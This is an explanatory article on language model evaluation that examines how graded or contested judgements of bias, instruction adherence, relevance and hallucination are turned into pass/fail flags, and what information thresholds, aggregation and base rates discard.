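# Turning Graded and Contested Judgements of AI Outputs into Pass/Fail Flags: What Is Lost

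## How a judgement about an output becomes a flag

In language model evaluation, binarisation means replacing a graded or contested judgement about an output with one of two values, such as pass or fail. People who build or audit these models routinely do this when they check whether a chatbot's answers are biased, follow instructions (adherence), address the question (relevance) or contain invented facts (hallucination). These properties come in degrees, and careful readers disagree about many cases, but evaluators often record only a yes or a no. How much the lost detail matters depends on what someone later uses the record for.

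A rater is a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that evaluators prompt to rate another system's outputs. A score is the number or grade a rater gives an output for one property. A flag is the two-valued verdict, and the threshold is the score at which the flag changes. A high score is good for some properties and bad for others, which is a common source of confusion in logs. For example, 0.9 is good for relevance but bad for toxicity. For a failure such as hallucination, raising the flag records that the failure is present, and the output passes if the flag is not raised.

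### From ratings to a pass rate

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, went the whole way from judgement to percentage in one study. They wanted to measure how readily chatbots feed the delusions of vulnerable users. They took conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, replayed them to each model under test, and collected the model's reply to each user message. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, then read every reply along with the messages before it and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The researchers turned each score *r* into a flag *s* by a fixed rule:

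*s* = 1 if *r* ≥ τ, and *s* = 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold for that behaviour. They added up the flags and divided by the number of replies. For GPT-5.4 and the endorsement of delusions the result was 1.2%.

The team set the threshold at 5 for the four behaviours that concern violence and self-harm, 7 for eight others and 9 for the remaining four. It had chosen these values in earlier work to maximise precision, the share of flags that match the majority verdict of human annotators. A score of 8 therefore raises a flag for endorsing a delusion but not for platonic affinity. The 1.2% figure would be the same whether the flagged replies scored 7 or 10.

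*DelusionEval* relied on a single judge. When there are several raters, the evaluator must combine their ratings before applying a threshold. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) formalises this process as an aggregation function that condenses each item's distribution of ratings, followed by a threshold that sorts the result into one of two categories. If six out of ten raters say that an answer is toxic, the evaluator can keep the proportion, 0.6, as a soft label, or keep only the majority answer, "toxic", as a hard label. An evaluator who takes the hard label has already binarised the judgement before applying a threshold.

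Evaluation software often takes this route by default. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets users set up a panel of LLM judges. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade wins when more than half of the panel returns it, and Inspect keeps the individual votes in the result's metadata. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* warns that most of Inspect's other ways of combining judges collapse the panel to one value and discard the information needed to measure agreement between judges. The "collect" option instead keeps every rating in a list.

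The last step is to average the flags into a pass rate, the share of outputs that pass on a given property. Many readers see only this number. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two uses of the flags. In content filtering, the flag determines whether a system shows or suppresses a particular output. In prevalence estimation, the evaluator wants the proportion of all outputs that have the property. They describe the choice of threshold as a policy decision in both cases.

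### Three things that 0.6 can mean

Suppose a travel company's chatbot answers a question about refunds, and the log records a hallucination score of 0.6 for the answer. That score could mean at least three things.

A judgement about an output may be a matter of degree, even when nobody doubts it. For example, three of an answer's five factual claims may be made up, with no support in the company's refund policy.

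The judgement may be a probability, as when the rater puts the chance that the answer contains an unsupported claim at 60%. The answer either contains one or does not, and somebody who looked up the policy could find out, which would move the probability to 0 or 1. Probabilities, unlike degrees, can also be checked for calibration. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 should have the property.

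The number may instead be the share of raters who applied a label, such as six out of ten people calling the answer hallucinated. Looking up the policy may not change this share if the raters disagree about what counts as hallucination. A different ten people might also produce a different share.

A threshold of 0.5 flags the answer on all three readings, but for different reasons. On the first, at least half of the answer is made up; on the second, an invented claim is at least as likely as not; on the third, at least half of the raters saw one. The three readings can also give different results. Suppose a reply has ten claims, nine of them sound and one a blatant fabrication that every rater spots. Its degree is 0.1, but its probability and rater share are both close to 1, so the same threshold passes it on the first reading and flags it on the other two.

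All three kinds of number are in use, sometimes within one company. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the filters for its Gemini models block content according to the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. It gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may find the second more severe. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* give each category of harm two scores, one for probability and one for severity. OpenAI's moderation service returns a true/false flag alongside scores from 0 to 1, which OpenAI's *Moderation* defines as the model's confidence. In its sample output, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. Because the scores measure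 confidence, the 0.38 does not mean that the frame is mildly graphic.

Rater shares come from datasets in which many annotators label each item. Civil Comments is a collection of about two million comments on news sites. Hugging Face's *civil comments* records that each comment's toxicity value is the fraction of annotators who applied the label, and the dataset's creators used a cutoff of 0.5 to sort comments into toxic and non-toxic. When developers train classifiers on these shares, the shares become probabilities. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the usual explanation, which is that if 7 raters in 10 call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. This is the probability that the next reader will find the comment toxic, not the probability that it *is* toxic, which may not exist for a contested comment.

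Users of these scores are not always sure which kind they have. One user of a family of toxicity classifiers asked its developers on GitHub whether the scores were probabilities or measured extent. The question can be hard to answer even when a scale's instructions are public. In the judge prompt that Moore and colleagues used, 5 is for "borderline or ambiguous cases" and 10 is for behaviour that is "strongly and unambiguously present". This scale combines strength and certainty, so a 5 may mean a mild but obvious instance or a possible strong one.

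### What a threshold separates and what it merges

If three answers have relevance scores of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.99 and the threshold is 0.7, the first fails and the other two pass. The flags separate the first two answers, which are 0.02 apart, but erase the difference of 0.28 between the second and third. Averaging the flags does not recover that difference. A system that always scores 0.71 has a pass rate of 100%, as does one that always scores 0.99, while a system that always scores 0.69 has a pass rate of zero.

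Near the threshold, chance may also affect the verdict. UK AISI cautions that with a judge model's default settings, the grades of borderline answers can change from one run to the next. A change of 0.02 would go unnoticed in a log of scores, but if it crosses the threshold, it can turn a fail into a pass in a log of flags.

Whether a score exactly at the threshold passes matters little unless the scale is coarse. Solace, a company whose software runs groups of AI agents, documents a judge that replies with one of five words, from "excellent" (1.0) through "adequate" (0.5) to "unacceptable" (0.0). Scores at or above 0.5 pass. If only scores above 0.5 passed, every "adequate" answer would fail, and the pass rate could drop a long way without any change in the answers. The sample pass-rate function in UK AISI's documentation uses the same rule, so an answer that counts as 0.5 in the mean score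 counts as a full pass in the pass rate.

Thresholds can still be appropriate. If a system must either show a reply or withhold it, passing scores of 0.71 and 0.99 lead to the same action, so the flag loses nothing needed for that decision. Some thresholds also have a meaning outside the evaluation. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, passes a solution at 50 raw points out of 100, equivalent to 4 grade points out of 18, because the German state examination uses that pass mark. The loss matters when someone later wants to know something else, such as how many answers would have passed at 0.8, which can be worked out from the scores but not from the flags.

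### Cutting a score, or asking for a verdict

Instead of converting a score into a flag, an evaluator can ask the rater a yes-or-no question from the start. The records from the two procedures look the same, but the second produces no score that a later reader could recover.

*RECITE* (2026), which tests how well models revise the eligibility criteria of clinical trials, collects both pass/fail verdicts and grades. Its judge compares each predicted criterion with the target and gives a verdict of 0 for incorrect or 1 for correct. Independently, it gives a grade from 0 to 4, where 3 means good correspondence with minor differences. The paper reports the share of predictions judged correct and, separately, the share graded 3 or above. The two judgements can disagree, since a judge could grade a prediction at 3 and still call it incorrect because of the minor differences.

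*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models each direct pass/fail verdict as a score on an unreported scale that the judge compares with one cutoff. This model is useful for working out what can and cannot be learned from verdicts, but it is an assumption about judges, not an observation of them. Direct pass/fail questions are simple to ask and answer, and they require the evaluator to write down what counts as a pass. They also force a rater who finds both answers defensible to choose one.

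### Flags in current software

Both procedures are standard in the commercial and open-source tools of 2026. MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, can run metrics from a separate library, DeepEval. In the example in Databricks' *DeepEval scorers*, the user sets a threshold of 0.7 for an answer-relevancy metric. MLflow returns "yes" or "no" as the main value and puts the underlying score, 0.85 in the example, in the metadata. The judges in MLflow's *Built-in LLM Judges* instead start with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the app's response directly address the user's input?"

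Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, added true/false verdicts to its LLM judges on 8 April 2026. Pakzad (2026), in *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, recommends them for decisions such as whether a request is out of scope, and numeric scores for continuous dimensions like helpfulness or faithfulness. That division is sensible, but customers can still ask for faithfulness as true or false. Three months later, the company let customers chart these verdicts and set alerts on them. For example, a team can track the rate of detected hallucinations and get an alert when it crosses a threshold (Wochinger, 2026, *Track and alert on boolean scores*). The alert is a second flag, produced by applying a threshold to a rate computed from the first flags. An engineer who receives it learns that too many answers failed, but not whether they failed narrowly or badly.

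Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, has the longest chain of steps. Its detectors score each output from 0.0, for no hit, to 1.0, for a vulnerability found, according to garak's reference manual. By default, the evaluator counts a score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. Garak uses the hits to calculate a pass rate for each pairing of probe and detector. It then compares that rate with those of a sample of other recent models and expresses the gap in standard deviations, as garak's *Calibration* explains. (Calibration here means comparison with competitors, not the statistical term.) A second set of cutoffs turns the result into a label, such as "competitive" for a result in the middle tenth.

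### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A detector can flag an output that lacks the property (a false positive) or fail to flag one that has it (a false negative). garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* measures these errors with precision, the share of raised flags that are right, and recall, the share of outputs with the property that the detector catches. Both require a correct answer to compare the flag with, which garak takes from a mix of human and LLM annotation. Where raters disagree for good reasons, it is less clear what the flag should match.

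How much the errors matter depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that have the property in the population under test. Imagine a hallucination detector that catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and run it on 1,000 answers at three base rates:

| Base rate | Hallucinated answers | Caught | Missed (false negatives) | Wrongly flagged (false positives) | Total flagged | Precision |
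|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 116 | 16% |

Every row uses the same detector. At a base rate of 50%, the two kinds of error cancel, so the total is correct even though 100 individual flags are wrong. That is good enough for estimating prevalence, but a filter that relied on these flags would still withhold sound answers. At a base rate of 2%, the detector flags nearly six times as many outputs as there are hallucinations, and about five in six of those flags are false.

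Base rates can differ that much within a single evaluation. Moore and colleagues report that the judge flagged 61.7% of GPT-5.4's replies for positive affirmation of the user, 1.2% for endorsing a delusion and 0.7% for facilitating violence. These are rates of flags, and the true rates may differ, especially in proportional terms where the behaviour is rare. At 0.7%, a handful of false positives could account for the whole figure.

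## How bias, adherence, relevance and hallucination are scored

Whether a flag for bias, adherence, relevance or hallucination is right depends on exactly what the rater had to judge. Evaluators often use the same word to mean different things, and even when they agree on the meaning, some cases are hard to decide.

### Ambiguous and vague questions

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguish two faults in rating instructions. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not specify the boundary between ratings. In their example, raters must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know the word as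 a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

A sentence of context about William would settle that case, but adding context doesn't remove vagueness. "Tall" has one clear meaning, yet there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*). "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and an evaluator who settles on emotional harm must still decide how much of it is enough to count as harmful.

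Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. An evaluator can split an ambiguous question into two clear ones and record a flag for each. Splitting does not help with a vague question, so the evaluator must either keep a graded score or choose a cutoff and justify it. If a log records only that six in ten raters answered "derogatory", nobody can tell later whether ambiguity or vagueness divided them.

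### Hallucination

Many current tools check for hallucination claim by claim. They are mostly built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, which documents a metric in an open-source evaluation library, describes the usual procedure. An LLM judge lists the claims in an answer and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved documents. The score is then

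faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims.

In the Ragas example, Einstein's birth is listed in the source as 14 March 1879, in Germany. The answer has the right country but gives the date as 20 March, so one of its two claims is right and it scores 0.5.

The judge gives every claim a binary verdict, even when the claim is doubtful, and these verdicts are then combined into a score that looks continuous. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes a setting, off by default, that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. An answer with 15 clearly faithful claims and 5 ambiguous ones therefore scores 1.0 by default and 0.75 with the setting on.

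Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot about a drug, and the answer makes 20 claims. The hospital's guideline supports 19 of them, and the other is a dose the model invented. The answer scores 0.95, which passes both the threshold of 0.7 in DeepEval's sample code and the library's default of 0.5. DeepEval also has a strict mode, which gives 1 to a perfect answer and 0 to any other, so one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The table compares this answer with three others.

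| Answer | Score | Threshold of 0.7 | "Any unsupported claim" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 supported claims, 1 invented dose | 0.95 | Pass | Fail |
| 19 supported claims, 1 wrong page number | 0.95 | Pass | Fail |
| 14 supported claims, 6 invented details | 0.70 | Pass | Fail |
| 1 supported claim, 1 invented dose | 0.50 | Fail | Fail |

The two answers get the same score, and the same verdict under either rule, even though the invented dose could injure a patient and the wrong page number could not. The score does not measure severity, so keeping it instead of the flag would not show which error is more serious.

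Answer length also affects both rules. The invented dose lowers the score of a 20-claim answer by 0.05 and that of a two-claim answer by 0.5, so adding safe statements can get an answer with a dangerous error past the threshold. The stricter rule fails long answers more often. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, it fails about 2% of two-claim answers and 18% of 20-claim answers.

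Even the 0.95 depends on the definition of support. Ragas requires that a claim can be inferred from the documents. In DeepEval's description of its calculation, a claim counts as long as it does not contradict them. A guideline that gives no dose does not contradict an invented dose, so the nurse's answer scores 1.0 under that definition. The FAQ on the same DeepEval page gives the stricter definition, under which only supported claims count.

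#### Importance and severity

Grading claims by importance can make a score more sensitive to serious errors. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important to the question. To test this, they took answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, for instance by changing the number of planets from eight to nine. For queries with a single correct answer, this reduced the share of all claims that were supported from 82.6% to 76.6%, and the share of vital claims that were supported from 72.8% to 48.7%.

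Flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim gave the clearest separation between the original answers and the falsified versions. The team flagged 89.5% of the falsified versions this way, but also 45.0% of the unaltered originals. Even so, a flag based on vital claims was more informative here than an average over all claims.

An error can also be unimportant to the question but still harmful. If the nurse had asked what the drug treats, a judge might label the sentence about the dose "less important", although it would still be the most dangerous one in the answer. In medicine, evaluators have seldom measured harm directly. A review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed the potential clinical harm from model errors, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency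 department encounter summaries* did consider potential harm for 100 patient visits, and concluded that it was low on average for individual errors. An "any error" flag would not distinguish those errors from a dangerous one.

In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), "severity" instead means how firmly a model's answer commits to something that is not in the image, scored from 1 to 5. Hallucination begins at level 3, a tentative false claim, and level 5 is a detailed fabrication, such as a false name with a description of its font. A flag set at level 3 treats both the same. Because the scale measures commitment and detail rather than potential harm, it would rate a confident error about a sign above a hesitant one about a drug.

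#### True statements that the source lacks

Suppose a summary adds that Paris is the capital of France, which the original article never mentions. Evaluators disagree about whether this is a hallucination. DataRobot, which sells software for building and monitoring AI systems, scores such an answer as hallucinated because its test is meant to catch agents that stray from their documents. The annotation protocol in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a study with 900 hand-labelled answers, does not penalise true additions, though one false claim is enough to flag an answer. Either rule can suit its purpose, but the same sentence gets opposite flags because "hallucinated" can mean either missing from the source or false.

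A precise definition can remove much of the disagreement. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, defines a hallucination as a fabricated claim presented as fact and counts a wrong answer given with visible uncertainty as only an error. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly, which is evidence that they could apply the definition consistently. Another evaluator might still want to flag uncertain wrong answers.

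In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead recorded disputed cases separately. Their annotators marked passages in news-style summaries as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". A benign hallucination goes beyond the source but is supported by general knowledge or logic, and readers would accept it. Whether a questionable passage counts as a hallucination depends on whom one asks. Each summary took the worst label of any passage in it. The researchers could then compute hallucination rates under three definitions. The rates for four models of that period are shown here, with each model's rank among ten in brackets.

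| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 15 points better than Phi-3-mini when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but 5 points worse when hallucinations of every kind counted. Claude had added many details that readers would probably have welcomed. With a single "hallucinated" flag, only one of these rankings could have been computed. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and with about 66 summaries per model, a 5-point gap is a difference of about three summaries. Detectors have since improved on this material. The best one in the original study had a balanced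 accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and a later judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

Several benchmarks from 2026 collect finer labels and then discard them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) asks annotators to mark each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, takes a majority vote, and reduces the result to one binary label for the whole response. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, sort responses into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and leave out the abstentions when they score detectors. They label whole responses because their benchmark covers summaries, code, mathematics and tool use, and a "claim" is hard to define consistently across these. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) instead proposes splitting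 "supported" into different kinds of support, a distinction that earlier schemes, which mostly classify errors, do not make.

### Adherence

"Adherence" may mean keeping to the supplied documents or doing what the user asked. In the first sense it is very close to the absence of hallucination. Databricks' *Scorers and LLM judges* describes one built-in judge as checking both whether the response is grounded in the context and whether the agent is hallucinating. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for AI agents, grades how well a response keeps to the preceding conversation on five levels, from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". If a user asks for one sentence and a chatbot replies with three paragraphs that are faithful to its documents, the reply adheres in the first sense but not in the second. A column headed "adherence: pass" does not show which sense was scored.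 The second sense can also overlap with hallucination, since *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists failure to follow instructions as one of seven kinds of medical hallucination.

For instructions, the main choice is how to combine several of them. The IFEval benchmark, presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), reports both the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction and the share of individual instructions it followed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, write the all-or-nothing rule as a product:

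pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ,

where each *v* is 1 if the response satisfies that instruction and 0 if it does not. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

Suppose two systems each receive four instructions per request. One breaks exactly one instruction in every reply. The other follows all four in three quarters of its replies and none in the rest. Both follow 75% of instructions, but their all-or-nothing pass rates are 0% and 75%. A company that needs replies that follow every instruction should prefer the second system. An engineer who wants to repair the first would need the verdict on each instruction, which might show that the system always breaks the same one.

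Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found such differences among real models. She gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 instructions, each checkable by a program, and scored the replies in three ways. One of these, the partial score, gives credit for near misses. If an instruction asks for 50 words, a 48-word reply fails it but still gets a partial score of about 0.96 for that instruction.

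| Model | Every instruction followed | Individual instructions followed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 56.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 74.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by the all-or-nothing measure and eleventh by the other two. Vasileva attributes such gaps to how much a model's failures cluster in the same replies. Some of Gemini's failures may also come from the set-up, because it put its answer inside the requested tags only 47% of the time and the program scored the entire reply when the tags were missing.

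The gap between the two measures widens quickly as instructions are added. When given eight at once, the models followed 40.7% of individual instructions on average but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every instruction had the same independent 40.7% chance of success, the second figure would be below 0.1%. It is higher partly because the average mixes strong models with weak ones. There is still a gap with fewer instructions. In *ComplexIF*, where the program-checked tasks have one to three instructions each, the average model passed 25.1% of tasks and 37.5% of individual instructions.

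A program can check whether a reply contains exactly three paragraphs, but even mechanical checks involve a choice about how strict to be. IFEval has a "loose" version that removes parts of a reply, such as its first line, before checking it again. This passes good replies that a literal check would fail, but it can also pass a reply that exceeds a word limit if removing the first line brings it under the limit.

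Evaluators usually rely on LLM judges to score vague instructions, such as those about tone or level of detail. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, models' scores moved by 5 to 9 points, but their ranking hardly changed. Some evaluators allow for degrees of adherence. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) labels each instruction "yes", "partial" or "no". The judge prompt in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) permits only 0 or 1 for exact formatting, but any value between them for something like the level of detail. *SEQUOR* (2026) instead filters out subjective instructions, keeping one only if each judge finds it non-subjective in at least 70% of the contexts tested. This makes its flags cleaner, but they cover only the part of adherence that is easy to agree on.

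### Relevance

Evaluators of RAG systems judge whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question and whether the final answer is. Databricks provides a separate judge for each. Neither judgement is about truth. DeepEval's documentation describes an answer with high relevance and low faithfulness as the classic confidently wrong answer, one that addresses the question directly with claims the documents do not support.

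The opposite failure is an answer full of true statements that omits what the user asked for. Wanner and colleagues also tested this by deleting the key information from answers. For single-answer queries, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.8%, while the share of vital points covered fell from 52.4% to 27.5%. A log with only a hallucination flag would not record these omissions.

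For documents, search engineers have long used graded scales. A common one runs from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (marginal) and 2 (relevant) to 3 (highly relevant). They often summarise a ranked list with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which a chapter from the technical publisher Manning describes as a measure of ranking quality with graded relevance. In a widely used version, a document with grade *g* at position *i* contributes

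(2^*g* − 1) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1).

The numerator is 7 for a highly relevant document, 3 for a relevant one and 1 for a marginal one. The denominator reduces this value more the lower the document is in the list. Dividing the sum of the reduced values by the sum for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1.

For example, a customer might search a travel company's site for refunds on cancelled flights. The search can return four pages: the cancelled-flight policy (grade 3), the general refund policy (2), a page on changing a booking (1) and the baggage rules (0). System A lists them in the order 3, 0, 2, 1, and System B in the order 1, 2, 3, 0. The table gives each system's nDCG with the original grades and with the grades reduced to a pass/fail flag in two ways.

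| Relevance recorded as | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 0 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Relevant if grade is 1 or more | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Relevant if grade is 2 or more | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Merging "marginal" with "relevant" reverses the result. System B gets a perfect score because its first three pages all count as relevant, even though the page the customer needs is third. System A loses marks for putting the baggage rules second. A threshold of 2 keeps the systems in the right order, but gives the general refund policy and the cancelled-flight policy the same score.

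The graded version assumes, among other things, that one highly relevant page is worth seven marginal ones. Another common version uses the grades as values, which narrows the gap to 0.93 against 0.79. Grades are also less important when the order of the pages doesn't matter. If a chatbot reads all four pages before answering, the evaluator mostly needs to know whether the cancelled-flight policy is among them, and a flag can record that. For cases where order matters, Ragas offers a measure called context precision, which Langfuse's *Evaluation of RAG with Ragas* says checks whether the relevant passages rank near the top.

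The grades can also be contested. A page about travel insurance may be highly relevant to a customer who bought a policy and useless to one who did not. If the query does not mention insurance, a rater who must assign one grade has to guess which kind of customer typed it.

### Bias

Some bias is visible in a single reply, such as an insult aimed at an ethnic group or a political opinion that the model presents as its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation of this kind, which uses about 500 questions. There are five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing personal political opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly, and refusing political questions without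 good reason. The judge then gives a final score between 0 and 1, where 0 is perfectly objective.

Among older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst overall scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either, so a rule that flags any score above zero would fail some of them. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but the post does not say where it draws the line between replies that show such signs and replies that do not. The share of flagged replies also does not show which of the five faults occurred, although an engineer would treat a needless refusal differently from an inflammatory answer.

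The scoring instructions leave much to the judge model's interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. The model has to choose a reading, and its choice then looks like a neutral application of the rules. More detailed definitions would reduce the ambiguity, but someone would still have to decide how much one-sidedness is too much. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one interpretation to be useful, but they object when that choice is hidden. They cite a better approach from content moderation, which runs several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case back to human policymakers when the verdicts conflict.

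Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how language models treated contentious topics. People's impressions of bias therefore do not simply follow their party, either.

#### Bias across many outputs

Other bias appears only when an evaluator compares outputs. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay arguing for each party's healthcare policy. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair gets a low score for even-handedness. A rater who saw only the bullet points might judge them brief but fair.

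Across 1,350 pairs, the scores ranged from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Llama 4, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%. The judge was also a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample, the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked, whereas Claude failed it. "Even-handed" could mean either an even tone or equal effort.

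The percentage of even-handed pairs also doesn't show which side a model favours. Suppose two models each treat 10% of pairs unevenly. The first favours the left in half of those pairs and the right in the rest, while the second favours the left in all of them. Both are 90% even-handed, but only the second has a consistent slant. To detect it, the evaluator would have to record which side got the better reply in each pair.

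Detecting disparities between groups requires comparing many outputs. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 reference letters, half for men and half for women. Every letter is warm and accurate, so a rater who checks them one at a time flags none for bias. But 60% of the letters for men mention leadership, compared with 40% of those for women. A stricter threshold for the bias flag would not reveal this disparity of 20 percentage points, because no single letter contains it. The evaluator could find it by flagging each letter that mentions leadership, provided that the log also records whom each letter was about.

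## Asking for yes or no, or asking for a grade

Once an evaluator has defined a property, raters can either say whether an output has it or grade the output on it. Grades look more informative, but many people who build AI products advise against them because they doubt that the extra detail is real.

### The case for pass/fail

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), Hamel Husain draws on his experience helping more than 30 companies set up evaluations. He tells them to have one domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health assistant, decide whether each interaction achieved the desired outcome. He and Shreya Shankar develop the argument in *AI Evals*, which answers questions from engineers and product managers they have taught.

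Husain and Shankar's first objection to a scale of 1 to 5 is that the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear, so different raters apply the scores differently. Raters also choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, so a 3 in a log may mean that the answer was mediocre, or only that the rater was unsure or in a hurry. A yes/no question has no middle option, and Husain and Shankar find that raters answer it faster.

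A rater who has to choose between pass and fail must work out what counts as a pass. Husain's experts write a critique with every verdict, detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and he later uses these critiques as examples in the LLM judge's prompt. This gives the company a written standard, which numeric scores alone would not have provided.

Finally, engineers can act on failed interactions by grouping them by cause, counting them and fixing the most common problem. Husain and Shankar warn that if a composite score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, a team may be pleased without knowing what improved for users. They add that detecting a difference takes a larger sample with grades than with pass/fail judgements, though this depends on how noisy the grades are.

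The grocery delivery company Instacart reached a similar view when it built LACE, which uses LLM judges to evaluate its customer support chatbot. Wu (2025), in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, explains that LACE checks each conversation against true/false criteria in five areas, such as answer correctness and efficiency. The team found that true/false answers were more consistent than scores from 1 to 10, matched human judgement more closely, and required less work on the prompts.

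One criterion is whether the chatbot's reply fits the context. Suppose a customer writes, "The shopper said my card was declined," and mentions paying with a digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so the declined card was the company's, and a reply about the customer's wallet doesn't fit the context. A judge with this information can give a firm yes or no. LACE was more than 90% accurate on criteria of this kind and nearly perfect on simple ones such as professionalism. Subjective criteria such as conciseness were the hardest. People's preferences varied on these, and the LLM judges were often stricter than people.

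Wu gives no figures for the comparison with the 1-to-10 scale. The accuracy figures come from a method in which two LLM agents argue for and against the chatbot before a third decides, and the team was also rewriting its criteria to match human ratings. LACE is good evidence that true/false criteria can work, but weaker evidence that they work better than grades.

Both approaches also keep more than the flag. LACE stores the judge's reasons and adds the true/false answers into a total for the conversation. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation. The expert passes it because the customer got what they asked for, but writes in the critique that the missing confirmation was a critical oversight. A reply that correctly names the capital of France also passes, and without the critiques, a reader could not tell this harmless pass from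 the risky one.

Another expert might have marked the cancellation as a fail. Husain avoids such conflicts by relying on a single expert, which keeps the labels consistent but leaves no record of whether anyone else would agree.

### Resolution and reliability

The resolution of a scale is the number of values it offers. Its reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from the raters. Adding values helps only while the differences they record are large compared with the noise in the ratings.

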